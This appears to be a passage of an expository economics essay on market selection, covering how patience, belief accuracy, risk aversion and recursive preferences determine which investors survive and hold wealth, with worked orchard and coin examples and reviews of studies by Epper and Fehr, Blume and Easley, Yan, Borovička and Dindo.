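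Under the saving rule above, a less patient newcomer with constant wages will accumulate capital when the steady return is higher than the newcomer's break-even rate, 1/β − 1. A stream of newcomers can keep the return above Anna's break-even rate, because they bring labour but no capital, and those who already own capital have to keep adding to it.

Newcomers can help people who are slightly less patient than Anna to keep some capital, but they do little for people who are much less patient. With logarithmic utility, Anna's consumption is multiplied by 0.99R each year. If wages and output per head are constant, her consumption can't grow faster than the population for ever, or she would eventually consume more than the whole economy produces. With population growth of 1% a year, R can therefore be at most 1.01/0.99, a return of about 2.0%. Only people with discount factors above about 0.98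 would accumulate capital at that return. Bruno would do so only if the population grew by more than 4.2% a year.

Government policy can have a similar effect. Bouché and Pakhnin show that public debt, a tax on wages or a subsidy to capital can move the economy from the steady state where only the most patient own capital to the one where others also own some. All three plausibly work by raising the return on saving. Public debt gives savers something to hold besides productive capital, a tax on wages leaves households with less to save, and a subsidy adds to the return directly.

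### Measured patience and wealth

If this mechanism operates in real economies, patient people should be wealthier than impatient people of the same age and income. Epper, Fehr and colleagues tested this in Denmark in *Time Discounting and Wealth Inequality* (2020). They invited 27,613 people born between 1973 and 1983 who had lived in Copenhagen at the age of seven to take part in an online experiment for real money. In February 2015, 3,620 of them (13%) completed it, and they earned an average of 245 kroner (about $38).

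Participants divided points worth money between an earlier and a later payment. In one task, each block of 100 points grew to 105 if the participant took it in 16 weeks instead of 8. A participant's measure of patience was the average share of blocks they put off across five such tasks, with returns of 5% to 25% over the eight weeks. The researchers then linked each person's answers to official records of income and wealth, which come mostly from banks, employers and other institutions rather than from the people themselves.

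They ranked people by wealth against others born in the same year. From 2001 to 2015, the most patient third ranked on average 6 to 7 percentiles above the least patient third. The gap between the most and least educated thirds was about as large, and the gap between people whose parents were in the richest and poorest thirds was about 15 percentiles.

The highest possible patience score was associated with a wealth rank 11.4 percentiles above that of the lowest, a difference of about 215,000 kroner, or roughly half the median person's wealth. The gap fell to 8.5 percentiles after the researchers controlled for 70 other variables, covering education, income, school grades, parents' wealth, the person's own wealth at 18 and attitude to risk. Patience alone accounted for only about 1% of the variation in wealth rank, so it is a weak predictor of any one person's position.

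Among the 1,353 people who were short of cash, with liquid assets worth less than a month's disposable income, patience had no detectable link with wealth. Among the other 2,157, people with the highest patience score ranked 11.1 percentiles higher in wealth than those with the lowest. Becker's model predicts something like this, since people who can't borrow any more end up equally poor whether they are fairly or extremely impatient.

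A correlation can't by itself show that patience makes people wealthy. Wealth might make people more patient, or at least make it easier for them to wait for a payment. The experiment offered returns of 32% to 145% a year, so anyone with spare savings or a cheap loan could profit by waiting, however impatient they were. Epper and colleagues respond that the link persists when they control for the interest rates people face. They also studied 2,548 Danes who had answered a survey question about patience at the age of 18 to 21, and those answers predicted wealth about three decades later.

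This makes it less likely that wealth explains the whole relationship, but patient people may differ from others in ways that the records don't capture. Researchers can't assign patience at random, and Epper and colleagues accept that their evidence that saving links patience to wealth can only be suggestive. But the wealth gap between patient and impatient people widened gradually between the ages of 18 and 40, as it would if patient people were saving more each year.

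The study is a better test of the mechanism than of Ramsey's end state, because its participants were about 37 years old on average and the conjecture concerns families over centuries. Epper and colleagues also cite macroeconomic models, beginning with one by Krusell and Smith in 1998, in which even small differences in discounting can greatly increase wealth inequality and bring it closer to observed levels. These models show that differences in patience could account for much of the concentration of wealth, but not that they do.

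The measured discount rates also look too high to use directly in Ramsey's model. They averaged between 39% and 51% a year, and Epper and colleagues' figures imply a standard deviation of very roughly 50 percentage points. If two people differed by that much, faced the same interest rate and could borrow freely, the less patient person's consumption would halve relative to the other's every couple of years. The wealth gaps in Denmark are far too small for that. The experiment probably ranks people by patience better than it measures their discount factors, and credit limits, taxes and inheritance may also keep real fortunes from diverging as fast as the model implies.

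## Patience and accurate beliefs in market selection

The families in Ramsey's model and its successors foresee the future correctly, but real investors disagree about it, and a patient one may keep investing in the wrong things. Economists who allow for disagreement have found that, under certain conditions, survival depends on both patience and accurate beliefs, and more of one can make up for less of the other. Their work grew out of an older argument about firms that did not involve patience.

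### The market selection hypothesis

After the Second World War, critics of economic theory argued that managers lack the information and tools to maximise profits. Armen Alchian in 1950 and Milton Friedman in 1953 replied that this might not matter, because firms that happen to behave like profit maximisers grow and the others shrink. On this view, economists can still assume that firms maximise profits. Blume and Easley later named this idea the market selection hypothesis.

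Alchian was more careful than Friedman. In a passage that Blume and Easley quote, he compared selection to a race, which "the relatively fastest" runner wins even if everyone is slow. Likewise, selection can favour only the kinds of firm that already exist. Tjalling Koopmans objected in 1957 that economists who believe in such a process should model it instead of assuming its result. When Dutta and Radner did so in 1999, they found that firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends keep too little in reserve, so a run of losses almost surely ruins them eventually. Firms with other policies have some chance of lasting for ever.

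In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner made a similar argument about investors. Cootner reasoned that if some people forecast prices better than others, they will grow richer, their trades will have more effect, and prices will move closer to true values. Economists took several more decades to work out when this holds.

### Saving rules and betting rules

In a model from 1992, Blume and Easley gave each trader a fixed rule for what fraction of wealth to save and another for how to divide the savings among Arrow securities. They found that if one trader's rules give a higher expected growth rate of wealth share than anyone else's, that trader ends up with all the wealth. No rules do better than saving at least as large a fraction as any other trader and dividing the savings in proportion to the true probabilities.

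The second half of that recipe comes from gambling, where it is called the Kelly rule. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, and a bookmaker pays 2 for every 1 staked on the side that comes up. A gambler must stake all her wealth on every toss but can split it between heads and tails. If she puts everything on heads, her expected gain is 20% a toss, but she loses everything on the first tail. If she puts 60% on heads and 40% on tails, her expected gain is only 4%, but over many tosses her wealth grows by about 2% a toss, faster than with any other fixed split.

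A high average return does not guarantee survival. De Long and colleagues showed in 1990 that traders with mistaken beliefs can earn higher expected returns than those with accurate beliefs because they take on more risk. Blume and Easley reply that survival depends on the expected growth rate of a trader's wealth, and that the extra risk may ruin these traders in the long run.

Accurate beliefs don't guarantee survival in the 1992 model either. Suppose one gambler knows that heads has a probability of 0.6 but is cautious, with a relative risk aversion, γ, of 2. Her best split between heads and tails is about 55 to 45, and her wealth grows by about 1.5% a toss. A second gambler wrongly believes the probability is 0.57 and has logarithmic utility, so he splits his wealth 57 to 43. This is closer to the 60 to 40 split that maximizes growth, and his wealth grows by about 1.8% a toss. If they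 start with equal wealth, he will typically have over 20 times as much as she does after 1,000 tosses.

These gamblers cannot choose how much to save. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose their savings as well as their investments, and found that those who predict accurately become the most prosperous. Blume and Easley (2006) extended this result to every Pareto-optimal plan in an economy with a ceiling on total resources, and added differences in patience.

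### An index of patience and accuracy

Their result follows from the orchard calculation, with one extra factor. Bruno (discount factor 0.95) now shares the orchard with David (discount factor 0.98). The crop is still 100 crates a year. Each year someone tosses a fair coin, and the owners can trade claims such as "one crate next year if heads". Bruno knows the coin is fair. David believes heads has a probability of 0.6 and never changes his mind.

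Each owner values a claim partly by how likely he thinks it is to pay out. An efficient plan therefore gives party i, after t tosses, a weight proportional to

λᵢ × βᵢᵗ × pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability that party i gave in advance to the exact sequence of heads and tails that has occurred. (Critch and Russell's theorem about an agent with several principals has the same kind of factor.) A head multiplies the ratio of David's weight to Bruno's by 0.6/0.5, or 1.2, because David thought it more likely. A tail multiplies the ratio by 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. One head and one tail together multiply it by 0.96, so David loses about 4% every two tosses by being wrong. But his patience multiplies the ratio by 0.98/0.95 on every toss, which comes to a gain of about 6.4% over two. The net effect is a rise of about 2.2% every two tosses.

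The general formula takes logarithms and averages over time. Suppose that outcome s occurs with true probability ρₛ in every period, whatever happened before, and that party i believes the probability is ρᵢₛ. Over a long run each outcome occurs in proportion to its true probability, so the logarithm of party i's weight changes by an average of ln βᵢ + Σ ρₛ ln ρᵢₛ per period. Subtracting Σ ρₛ ln ρₛ, which is the same for everyone, leaves the survival index:

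sᵢ = ln βᵢ − Iᵢ, where Iᵢ = Σ ρₛ ln(ρₛ/ρᵢₛ)

Iᵢ is the relative entropy of party i's beliefs. It is zero if those beliefs are correct, and positive otherwise. Subtracting it from ln β has the same effect as adding it to the party's discount rate, so inaccurate beliefs lower the index in the same way that impatience does.

If one party has a higher index than another, the ratio of its weight to the other's grows without limit, so the other party vanishes for the same reason Bruno did when he shared the orchard with Anna. In Blume and Easley's theorem, any trader whose index is below the highest in the market vanishes.

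Blume and Easley also explain why people with wrong beliefs agree to trades that ruin them. David is certain that 60% of all tosses will be heads in the long run, so he places no value on fruit he would receive only if the share of heads settled at 50%. He gladly trades it for fruit he would receive if the share settled at 60%. Bruno takes the other side of these trades, and the share does settle at 50%. David can make up for his losses only through his patience, which leads him to keep trading earlier fruit for later fruit.

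Sandroni's finding is easy to overstate because it compares only people with the same discount factor. *Market selection in large economies* leaves out this condition when it summarises his paper and Blume and Easley's as showing that prices come to reflect the most accurate traders' beliefs. When discount factors differ, an accurate trader can lose to a more patient trader with mistaken beliefs.

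### Why attitudes to risk drop out

The index does not depend on γ or any other feature of the utility function, although γ was decisive for the two gamblers. As in the riskless orchard, γ affects only how much consumption changes when the weights shift. With the standard power form of utility, a vanishing party's consumption falls in the long run at a rate equal to the gap between its index and the highest one, divided by γ. If the gap is 0.02, parties with γ = 1 and γ = 4 both vanish, but the first loses about 2% of its consumption per period and the second about 0.5%.

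Attitudes to risk can therefore change the order in which losers fade. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) shows that a newcomer can reverse which of two existing traders does better. Suppose the first trader has γ = 1 and the second has γ = 3, and the first trader's index is higher by 0.01. With only these two in the market, the second vanishes. If a third trader arrives with an index 0.02 above the first's, the first loses 2% per period and the second only 1%, so the trader with the worse index now fades more slowly.

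The result covers people who maximise expected utility using a single set of probabilities. Blume and Easley describe a model by Scott Condie that also includes people who consider a range of probabilities and judge each plan by the ones that are worst for it. When the economy's total resources are uncertain, these people vanish in the presence of expected-utility maximisers with accurate beliefs, even if the true probabilities lie well inside their range. When the total is certain, they can survive but have no effect on prices.

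### How much patience makes up for a wrong belief

For a fair coin, David's belief of 0.6 has a relative entropy of 0.0204. His index is ln 0.98 − 0.0204, or about −0.0406, while Bruno's is ln 0.95, or about −0.0513. David outlasts Bruno even though Bruno is right about the coin. If David's discount factor were 0.96, his index would be about −0.0612 and he would vanish.

The table gives the discount factor that a mistaken trader needs to match an accurate one whose discount factor is 0.95.

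| Believed probability of heads (true value 0.5) | Relative entropy | Discount factor needed to match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 0.950 |
| 0.55 | 0.0050 | 0.955 |
| 0.60 | 0.0204 | 0.970 |
| 0.65 | 0.0472 | 0.996 |
| 0.70 | 0.0872 | none below 1 |

Small errors lower a trader's index only slightly, because relative entropy grows roughly with the square of the error. Patience can't always make up for large errors, because it can raise the index only by a limited amount, while errors can lower it without limit. For example, a trader who puts the probability of heads above about 0.656 loses to Bruno even with a discount factor of almost 1.

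When David outlasts Bruno, prices end up wrong. A claim that pays a crate next year if the coin lands heads will cost close to one and a half times as much as the same claim on tails, although both are equally likely to pay. Blume and Easley prove more generally that, in an economy whose total resources are constant, if one trader has the highest index, prices converge to that trader's beliefs, whether or not they are right.

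The shift in wealth is slow. With logarithmic utility, the ratio of David's wealth to Bruno's grows by about 1.07% per toss on average, so a hundredfold change takes about 430 tosses. By then, the logarithm of the ratio has an expected change of 4.6 and a standard deviation of about 4.2, so there is roughly a one in seven chance that bad luck will have made David lose ground to Bruno. The expected change reaches twice the standard deviation only after about 1,440 tosses. The crossover date was certain in the riskless orchard, but when the parties bet on uncertain events, the index predicts very little about the first few centuries.

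### Prices as a record of bets

Blume and Easley show that when traders have logarithmic utility and equal patience, market prices at every step equal the forecasts of a statistician who updates by Bayes' rule, with the traders' beliefs as hypotheses and their initial wealth shares as the starting odds. Suppose Bruno and David had the same discount factor and equal wealth. The price of the heads claim, as a share of the combined price of both claims, would be the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs, or 0.55. After a head, David's share of wealth would rise from 50% to about 54.5%. A statistician who began with even odds between "the probability is 0.5" and "the probability is 0.6" would also give the second hypothesis about 54.5% after seeing one head.

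Unequal patience undermines this, because the odds then shift by a further 3.2% towards David's hypothesis on every toss, however the coin lands. Even with equal patience, selection can only pick the best of the beliefs traders already hold. Blume and Easley conclude that the market can be no better informed than its fittest trader. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* finds, however, that prices can be more accurate than the most accurate person in the market when people also learn, naively, from prices.

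David's stubbornness harms him far more than ignorance would. Suppose he starts out thinking every possible bias of the coin equally likely, and learns from the tosses. After 1,000 tosses, half of them heads, he has given the actual sequence about 1/25 of the probability that Bruno gave it. If he instead holds to his fixed belief of 0.6, the fraction is less than one in 700 million. The fraction for the learner keeps shrinking, but more and more slowly, and after a million tosses it is still about 1/800.

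If both parties are equally patient, even this slow loss eventually leaves the learner with almost nothing. Blume and Easley find that among equally patient Bayesian learners, those who have to estimate fewer quantities drive out the rest, although all of them eventually learn the truth. But a small difference in patience outweighs this disadvantage. After about 3,700 tosses, a learner with a discount factor of 0.951 would have recovered what he had lost to Bruno, and he would go on to take nearly everything. In the long run, differences in patience matter more than how quickly people learn, provided that they do learn.

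Traders can also tie for the highest index. If two equally patient traders bet on a fair coin, and one believes the probability of heads is 0.4 while the other believes it is 0.6, neither has an advantage. Their relative wealth wanders at random, and each comes to hold almost everything infinitely many times. Prices swing between the two beliefs without settling. When each period has four or more possible outcomes, a trader who ties for the highest index can still vanish if the beliefs of the others in the tie surround his own. This can happen to a perfectly accurate trader who is less patient than the others.

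Massari studies a third trader who joins two such rivals and copies the beliefs of whichever is ahead. The lead keeps changing forever, and the copier loses wealth before each change because it still bets like the old leader while the new one catches up. These losses accumulate until the copier vanishes. One of Blume and Easley's 2006 theorems incorrectly implies that the copier would come to dominate. *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (Massari 2013) had already shown that the theorem can be misleading. Massari's condition compares each trader's βᵗp with the sum over all traders instead of with one rival at a time. The correction matters for close contests but doesn't change the ranking by index.

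### When people can't bet on what they disagree about

The index gives the right ranking only if the parties can trade on every event. This is the result's most serious limit, because real markets are far from complete. Traders with inaccurate beliefs lose by taking bad bets, and if those bets aren't available, their mistakes may do them no harm or even help them.

Blume and Easley give an example with a single asset, whose true gross return is always 2. Two traders who buy it from a third have the same discount factor, about 0.354, and the same γ, one half. One knows the true return, while the other always expects 3. With these preferences, the best fraction of wealth to save is one eighth of the expected return. The accurate trader therefore saves a quarter of his wealth each period, and the optimist saves three eighths. Since both earn the same actual return, the ratio of the optimist's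 wealth to the accurate trader's grows by half every period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

The accurate trader makes no mistake by his own standards. He saves less because he knows that saving pays less than the optimist expects, and his consumption vanishes because he has no way to profit from the optimist's error. If there were a separate claim that paid only when the return was 3, he could sell it to the optimist at a good price and never have to pay out, and the optimist's consumption would vanish instead. Without such a claim, optimism has the same effect on saving as extra patience.

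The example depends on γ being below 1. People with logarithmic utility save the same fraction whatever return they expect, and people with a higher γ save less when they expect a higher return. Optimism would not help either group. Blume and Easley report Sandroni's observation that accurate traders with logarithmic utility are favoured even when markets are incomplete.

Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, show that a trader who is both less patient and less accurate can survive too. They start with two identical traders, who have no reason to trade. They then make one slightly less patient and give her mistaken beliefs that exactly offset the change, so she still has no wish to trade at the existing prices. Each trader consumes her own income forever, and both survive.

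Suppose that Bruno and Ivan, whose discount factors are 0.95 and 0.90, each receive an income of 1 in a bad year and 2 in a good one. Both have bad years at the same time, and good and bad years are equally likely. They have logarithmic utility, and they can trade only a bond that pays 1 next year whatever happens. In a bad year, the bond is worth 0.95 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5), or about 0.71, to Bruno. Ivan is less patient, so with the same beliefs he would value it at about 0.68 and would want to borrow from Bruno. But if Ivan believes that bad years have a probability of 0.583, he has more reason to save, and he also values the bond at about 0.71. In good years both valuations double, so the two still agree.

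Ivan's index is about 0.068 below Bruno's, and in complete markets his consumption would shrink by about 7% a year relative to Bruno's. Here it doesn't shrink. The two would like to bet on whether next year will be bad, but they can't do so with the bond, because it pays the same either way. Ivan's error also raises the price of the bond. If he learned the truth, he would try to borrow, and the price would fall.

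Coury and Sciubba's theorem holds for any number of assets smaller than the number of possible outcomes, though their construction requires two traders with identical incomes who never trade. They also describe an opposite effect, found by Beker and Chattopadhyay in an incomplete market with two traders, uncertain incomes and a single asset. Under certain conditions, either one trader vanishes or both repeatedly come arbitrarily close to consuming nothing, even if they are equally patient and have the same, correct beliefs. In incomplete markets, then, an impatient and mistaken trader may survive while a patient and accurate one vanishes, and no known simple index predicts the outcome.

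### A crowd with every possible opinion

Blume and Easley also assume a finite number of traders. Massari's later paper, *Market selection in large economies*, keeps complete markets and bounded resources but assumes a continuum of traders. Its main example uses an urn that starts with one red ball and one white. In each period someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. One group of traders sees the urn's contents before every draw, so they always know the true probabilities. In a second group, each trader has a fixed belief about the probability of red, and together they hold every belief from 0 to 1. All traders have the same discount factor and γ, with γ below 1.

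The informed group eventually loses its share of the wealth. Over time the proportion of red balls settles at a value nobody can know in advance, and some members of the second group believed in roughly that proportion from the start. They are wrong about how the urn works and right about the proportion only by luck, but they end up with the wealth. The second group as a whole bets as if it had correct beliefs. It also saves more, because each member, like the optimist with the single asset, expects a high return on the outcomes he believes in.

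Prices still become correct, so accurate prices are not evidence that accurate traders have prospered. The informed group also declines slowly. At γ = 0.5, its consumption relative to the second group's is proportional to 1/√t, so the ratio falls tenfold each time the total elapsed time grows a hundredfold. A fixed difference in discount factors changes the ratio exponentially, so if the informed traders were even slightly more patient than the crowd, their patience would eventually outweigh the crowd's extra saving.

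## How growth and the form of preferences can defeat patience

When an economy's total resources are bounded, relative risk aversion, γ, affects only how fast the losing parties' shares shrink. If total resources grow forever, γ can determine which parties lose, and a patient party with accurate beliefs can lose almost its entire share to an impatient one.

### A growing orchard

Alma and Ben share an orchard whose crop starts at 100 crates and grows by 2% a year for ever, without any risk. Alma's discount rate is 1% a year and her γ is 4. Ben's discount rate is 3% and his γ is 1. If the crop stayed at 100 crates, Alma would end up with nearly all of it. With growth, the party that wins is the one with the lowest value of

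discount rate + γ × growth rate

which is 1 + 4 × 2 = 9% for Alma and 3 + 1 × 2 = 5% for Ben. His share goes to one and hers to zero.

This sum is the interest rate at which a party chooses to let its consumption grow as fast as the economy. When a household can save and borrow freely, its consumption grows at the gap between the interest rate and its discount rate, divided by γ. If Alma owns almost everything, her consumption must grow at about 2% a year, so the interest rate must be 9%. At that rate Ben saves enough for his consumption to grow by 6% a year, so he gains on her. If Ben owns almost everything, the interest rate is 5% and Alma's consumption grows by (5 − 1)/4 = 1% a year, so Ben gains on her in this case too.

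In the table, the two start with equal consumption, and their utilities are scaled so that their weights start equal too. Alma's effective weight then rises throughout because she is more patient.

| Year | Total crop | Alma's effective weight | Alma's crates | Alma's share of the crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% | 50 | 50% |
| 50 | 272 | 73% | 89 | 33% |
| 100 | 739 | 88% | 153 | 21% |
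| 200 | 5,460 | 98% | 430 | 8% |
| 300 | 40,343 | 99.8% | 1,185 | 3% |

The crop doubles about every 35 years. If both owners' consumption doubled with it, the value of an extra crate would halve for Ben and fall to a sixteenth of its earlier level for Alma. For the plan to keep the same split, Alma's weight relative to Ben's would have to rise eightfold over those 35 years. The gap in their discount rates only doubles it, so most of the extra fruit goes to Ben.

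Alma's share vanishes, but she consumes more every year, and by year 300 she has over twenty times as much as she started with. She chooses this path because she expects to be richer later and dislikes uneven consumption, so she wants some of the future growth early. Once the interest rate is close to 5%, she consumes about 4% of her wealth a year and Ben about 3%, so Alma saves less even though she is more patient.

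Growth of more than about 0.67% a year produces this reversal. At slower rates Alma's sum is lower and she wins. If the two had the same γ, growth would add the same amount to both sums and patience would decide the outcome, as it does with a constant crop.

### Adding risk and mistaken forecasts

Yan (2008), in *Natural Selection in Financial Markets*, studied an economy in which growth is uncertain and some investors are wrong about its average rate. He found that an investor survives if and only if he has the lowest survival index, which depends on his patience, the accuracy of his beliefs and his relative risk aversion. For an economy of this kind, the first-order condition gives the index

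discount rate + γ(μ − ½σ²) + ½(e/σ)²

where μ is the average growth rate of the total, σ is its yearly volatility and e is the investor's error about μ. Without growth or risk in the total, only the discount rate and the penalty for wrong beliefs remain, as in the index for bounded economies, except that here the lowest value wins.

Volatility appears in the middle term because it lowers typical growth. A crop that rises by 20% one year and falls by 20% the next ends up 4% smaller, although the average of the two changes is zero. With a volatility of 2% a year, the reduction is only 0.02 percentage points, so it rarely matters. The last term can be large. At the same volatility, overestimating growth by 0.2 points a year adds 0.5 points to an investor's index, and overestimating it by 0.5 points adds 3.1.

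Even so, a small difference in γ can outweigh a mistake. Suppose typical growth is 2% and two investors are equally patient. One is accurate and has a γ of 1.3, which adds 2.6 points to his discount rate. The other has a γ of 1 but overestimates growth by 0.2 points. His γ adds 2 points and his mistake adds 0.5, so his total is lower and he takes over. Yan also concludes that an investor whose beliefs are persistently and substantially wrong may dominate the market if preferences vary even slightly.

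Yan also reports that selection is "excessively slow" in his calibrations, even when everyone has the same preferences. The QuantEcon lecture *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics under Recursive Preferences* gives an example with two equally patient parties who have the same γ. One is accurate, and the other overestimates growth by 0.2 percentage points a year, when growth has a volatility of 2%. If they start with equal weights, the mistaken party still has a 24% chance of having the larger weight after 200 years and a 6% chance after 1,000. A gap of half a percentage point in discount rates would shift the weights at the same average speed, but without the randomness.

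### When γ itself changes

All these calculations keep each party's γ constant as it grows richer. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, dropped that assumption for parties who share one utility function and one discount rate and differ only in beliefs. They found that the party with worse forecasts loses its share if either total resources or γ has an upper limit. If γ rises without limit as consumption grows, the outcome depends on how fast it rises relative to the accumulated forecast errors. They conclude that results from the usual constant-γ models are not robust, because selection can fail for utility functions arbitrarily close to the ones those models use.

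Diverging beliefs still push the parties' marginal utilities apart. But if γ is very high, a small percentage difference in consumption produces a huge difference in marginal utility, so neither party's share has to vanish.

A gap in patience enters the first-order condition in the same way. Suppose Alma and Ben keep their discount rates of 1% and 3% but now have the same utility function, for which γ is 0.04 times the number of crates consumed, so it is 2 at 50 crates and 20 at 500. If they start with 50 crates each, the efficient plan increases Alma's lead over Ben by half a crate each year. Her share peaks at about 55% in year 50. By year 200 her lead is 100 crates, but the crop is 5,460 crates, so her share is back to 51%. Both survive, although they differ only in patience.

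Few people behave as if γ rose like that. Someone with this utility function would turn down the same gamble over 100 crates whether they had 1,000 crates or a million. But the example shows that a growing total can protect impatient parties even when everyone has the same attitude to risk at each level of consumption.

Kogan and colleagues also distinguish survival from influence on prices. Prices respond to how much a party's share of consumption fluctuates, and these fluctuations can stay large relative to those of the economy even as the share goes to zero. This too requires γ to rise without limit.

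### Separating risk from time

Alma lost her share in an orchard without risk, so her attitude to gambles cannot have been the cause. The standard utility function uses γ for two things: how much a party dislikes risk, and how much it dislikes having more at one date than another. Larry Epstein and Stanley Zin popularised a form of preferences that separates them. Economists call such preferences recursive, because a party's utility today depends on its consumption today and on its own utility tomorrow:

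Uₜ = [(1 − β) cₜ^(1−1/ψ) + β Rₜ^(1−1/ψ)]^(1/(1−1/ψ))

Here Rₜ is the certain level of future utility that the party considers as good as its uncertain prospects, and γ is used only to compute Rₜ. The new parameter ψ, the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, measures the party's willingness to shift consumption over time. If the interest rate rises by one percentage point, a party facing no risk plans for its consumption to grow ψ percentage points faster. The standard form is the special case in which ψ = 1/γ.

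In a growing economy without risk, control then goes to the party with the lowest sum of the discount rate and growth divided by ψ. If Alma's ψ were 1 instead of a quarter, her sum would be 3% against Ben's 5%, and she would win no matter how much she disliked risk.

The separation matters more when there is risk and investors disagree. In *Survival and Long-Run Dynamics with Heterogeneous Beliefs under Recursive Preferences*, Borovička (2020) studied two types of investor who have identical preferences but disagree about the economy's average growth. He found that for broad ranges of plausible parameters in which γ exceeds 1/ψ, the less accurate investors survive alongside the more accurate ones or even dominate.

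### How a mistaken investor stays in the market

Borovička determines who survives by examining the case where one party has almost nothing. The other party then holds almost all the assets and consumes almost everything, so its preferences and beliefs determine prices, and its wealth grows at the same rate as the economy. The small party survives if its wealth grows faster than this at those prices, where growth means the average change in the logarithm of wealth. This is the test applied to Alma and Ben above.

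Three things determine how fast the small party grows:

- An optimist holds more of the risky asset, and earns the extra return that risky assets usually pay.
- Large bets make wealth more volatile, which lowers its long-run growth.
- A party that disagrees with market prices sees bargains and expects a high return on its own portfolio. If ψ is above 1 it responds by saving more, and if ψ is below 1 by saving less.

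Suppose an accurate investor trades with an optimist who overestimates growth by 0.5 percentage points a year, where volatility is 2%, γ is 5 and ψ is 1.5. When the optimist is poor, she borrows two and a half times her wealth to buy more of the risky asset. When the accurate investor is poor, he bets against the asset, because the optimist's buying has raised its price so much that its true expected return is below the riskless rate. The formulas that QuantEcon sets out give the following figures for how much faster the poor party's wealth grows than the rich party's.

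| Percentage points a year | Optimist poor | Accurate investor poor |
|---|---|---|
| Extra return on the portfolio | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| Cost of volatility | −0.225 | −0.025 |
| Saving, if ψ = 1.5 | 0.563 | 0.063 |
| Total, if ψ = 1.5 | 0.838 | 0.788 |
| Saving, if ψ = 0.2 (the standard form) | −0.900 | −0.100 |
| Total, if ψ = 0.2 | −0.625 | 0.625 |

With a ψ of 1.5, whichever party is poor catches up, so both survive and their shares keep fluctuating. In the standard form, the optimist's portfolio does just as well, but she saves too little and vanishes. Borovička (2013), in a working version with the same title, notes that betting and saving offset each other in the standard form. A higher γ makes the small party bet more cautiously, but it also lowers ψ, so the party saves less. He argues that earlier researchers overlooked this because they could derive the long-run result for standard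 preferences from a planner's problem, without examining how each investor trades and saves.

The outcome changes with γ. For the same optimist and a ψ of about 1.5, QuantEcon finds four ranges:

| γ | Who survives |
|---|---|
| Below 0.39 | Either party may take everything, depending on luck |
| 0.39 to 1.47 | The accurate investor alone |
| 1.47 to 10.7 | Both |
| Above 10.7 | The optimist alone |

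At the lowest values of γ, investors bet so heavily that a party with early losses takes ever larger risks and usually goes broke. At the highest values, the two parties hold similar portfolios, so the optimist loses little from her error, and the return for taking risk is so high that her slightly larger holding of the risky asset is enough for her to win.

QuantEcon also proves that both parties can survive only if γ is greater than 1/ψ, and that luck can decide the winner only if γ is less than 1/ψ. A ψ above 1 helps both survive but isn't necessary. For example, if the optimist overestimates growth by only 0.2 points, both survive at a γ of 5 and a ψ of two thirds.

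Larger errors in belief do not necessarily make a party less likely to survive. In the limit of extremely large errors, QuantEcon finds that a mistaken investor coexists with an accurate one if ψ exceeds 1 + 1/γ, which is 1.2 when γ is 5. An extreme pessimist can also survive, because she bets against the risky asset and expects such a high return that she saves heavily. A mild pessimist, who makes no such bet, is less likely to survive.

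Borovička argues that much of the asset-pricing literature uses parameter values at which both parties survive. Economists chose those values partly because they help models reproduce share and bond prices, and this fit is indirect evidence of how willing people are to shift consumption over time. The results also depend on the assumption that investors never revise their beliefs.

### The same effect without a difference in saving

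Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, reached similar conclusions by a different method, which also works for more than two parties. He asks what discount factor and beliefs a party with logarithmic utility would need in order to make the same choices as the party he is studying. He calls these the studied party's effective discount factor and effective beliefs. His survival index has the same form as the one for bounded economies, but uses these effective values instead of the party's own discount factor and beliefs.

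When ψ is 1, the effective discount factor is β. Equally patient parties therefore save the same fraction of their wealth, and only their bets matter. In Dindo's main example, the total is equally likely to double or stay the same each period, and both parties have a γ of 2. One party knows the true odds, while the other thinks the probability of doubling is 70%.

Claims on the good outcome are cheap, because there will be plenty to consume if it happens. When the accurate party owns almost everything, its caution leads it to put only 33% of next period's budget into those claims, while the optimist puts in 43%. When the optimist owns almost everything, the figures are 43% and 54%. The split that makes wealth grow fastest is 50%, and the optimist is closer to it in both cases. Her optimism offsets her caution, and the accurate party vanishes. (The cautious gambler who knew the odds of the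 coin lost for the same reason.)

If the optimist instead believes the probability is 80%, each party puts in 50% when it is poor and a less suitable fraction when it is rich, so both survive. When Dindo gives his parties standard preferences with the same γ, the accurate party wins again, because it saves enough more to outweigh its worse portfolio.

### What this means for patience

Borovička and Dindo mostly give everyone the same discount rate, so their results are about accuracy, but their methods can also handle differences in patience. When ψ is 1, the gap in patience adds directly to the difference between two parties' indices. Suppose the 70% optimist in Dindo's example has a discount factor of 0.95. The accurate party vanishes if its own discount factor is below about 0.956. Both parties survive if it is between 0.956 and about 0.9985, and the accurate party takes over if it is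 higher.

Standard models have a single tipping point, at which one party's patience exactly offsets the other's advantage. Recursive preferences can widen that point into a range in which both parties survive, and the width of the range depends on the case. In Borovička's economy, QuantEcon's formula for how much an investor consumes implies that each percentage point of difference in discount rates changes relative wealth growth by ψ percentage points. With the figures in the first of the two tables above and a ψ of 1.5, both parties survive only if their discount rates are within about half a percentage point of each other. If the gap is larger, the more patient party wins, whether or not its beliefs are accurate.

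Measured differences in patience are far larger than half a point. Even if most of the measured spread comes from flawed methods, the rest could easily be enough to determine which of these two investors prevails. Recursive preferences are therefore a serious objection to the claim that markets select for accurate beliefs, but a weaker objection to the claim that they select for patience. Differences in willingness to shift consumption over time are a greater threat to the patient party, because growth multiplies them, as it did in Alma's case.

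### Patience that falls as a party grows richer

In Borovička's model, a party that becomes poor sees more bargains and, when ψ is above 1, saves more as a result, as if it had become more patient. Lucas and Stokey built a similar effect into preferences in 1984. Borovička describes their condition, increasing marginal impatience, as requiring rich parties to discount the future more than poor ones.

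Suppose the crop is again a constant 100 crates. Alma's discount rate is 1% plus 0.04 percentage points for each crate she consumes per year, and Ben's is 3% plus the same amount per crate. For a division to last, neither person's weight in the plan can grow relative to the other's, so their discount rates must be equal. The rates are equal when Alma consumes 50 crates more than Ben, so she gets 75 crates, he gets 25, and both discount at 4%.

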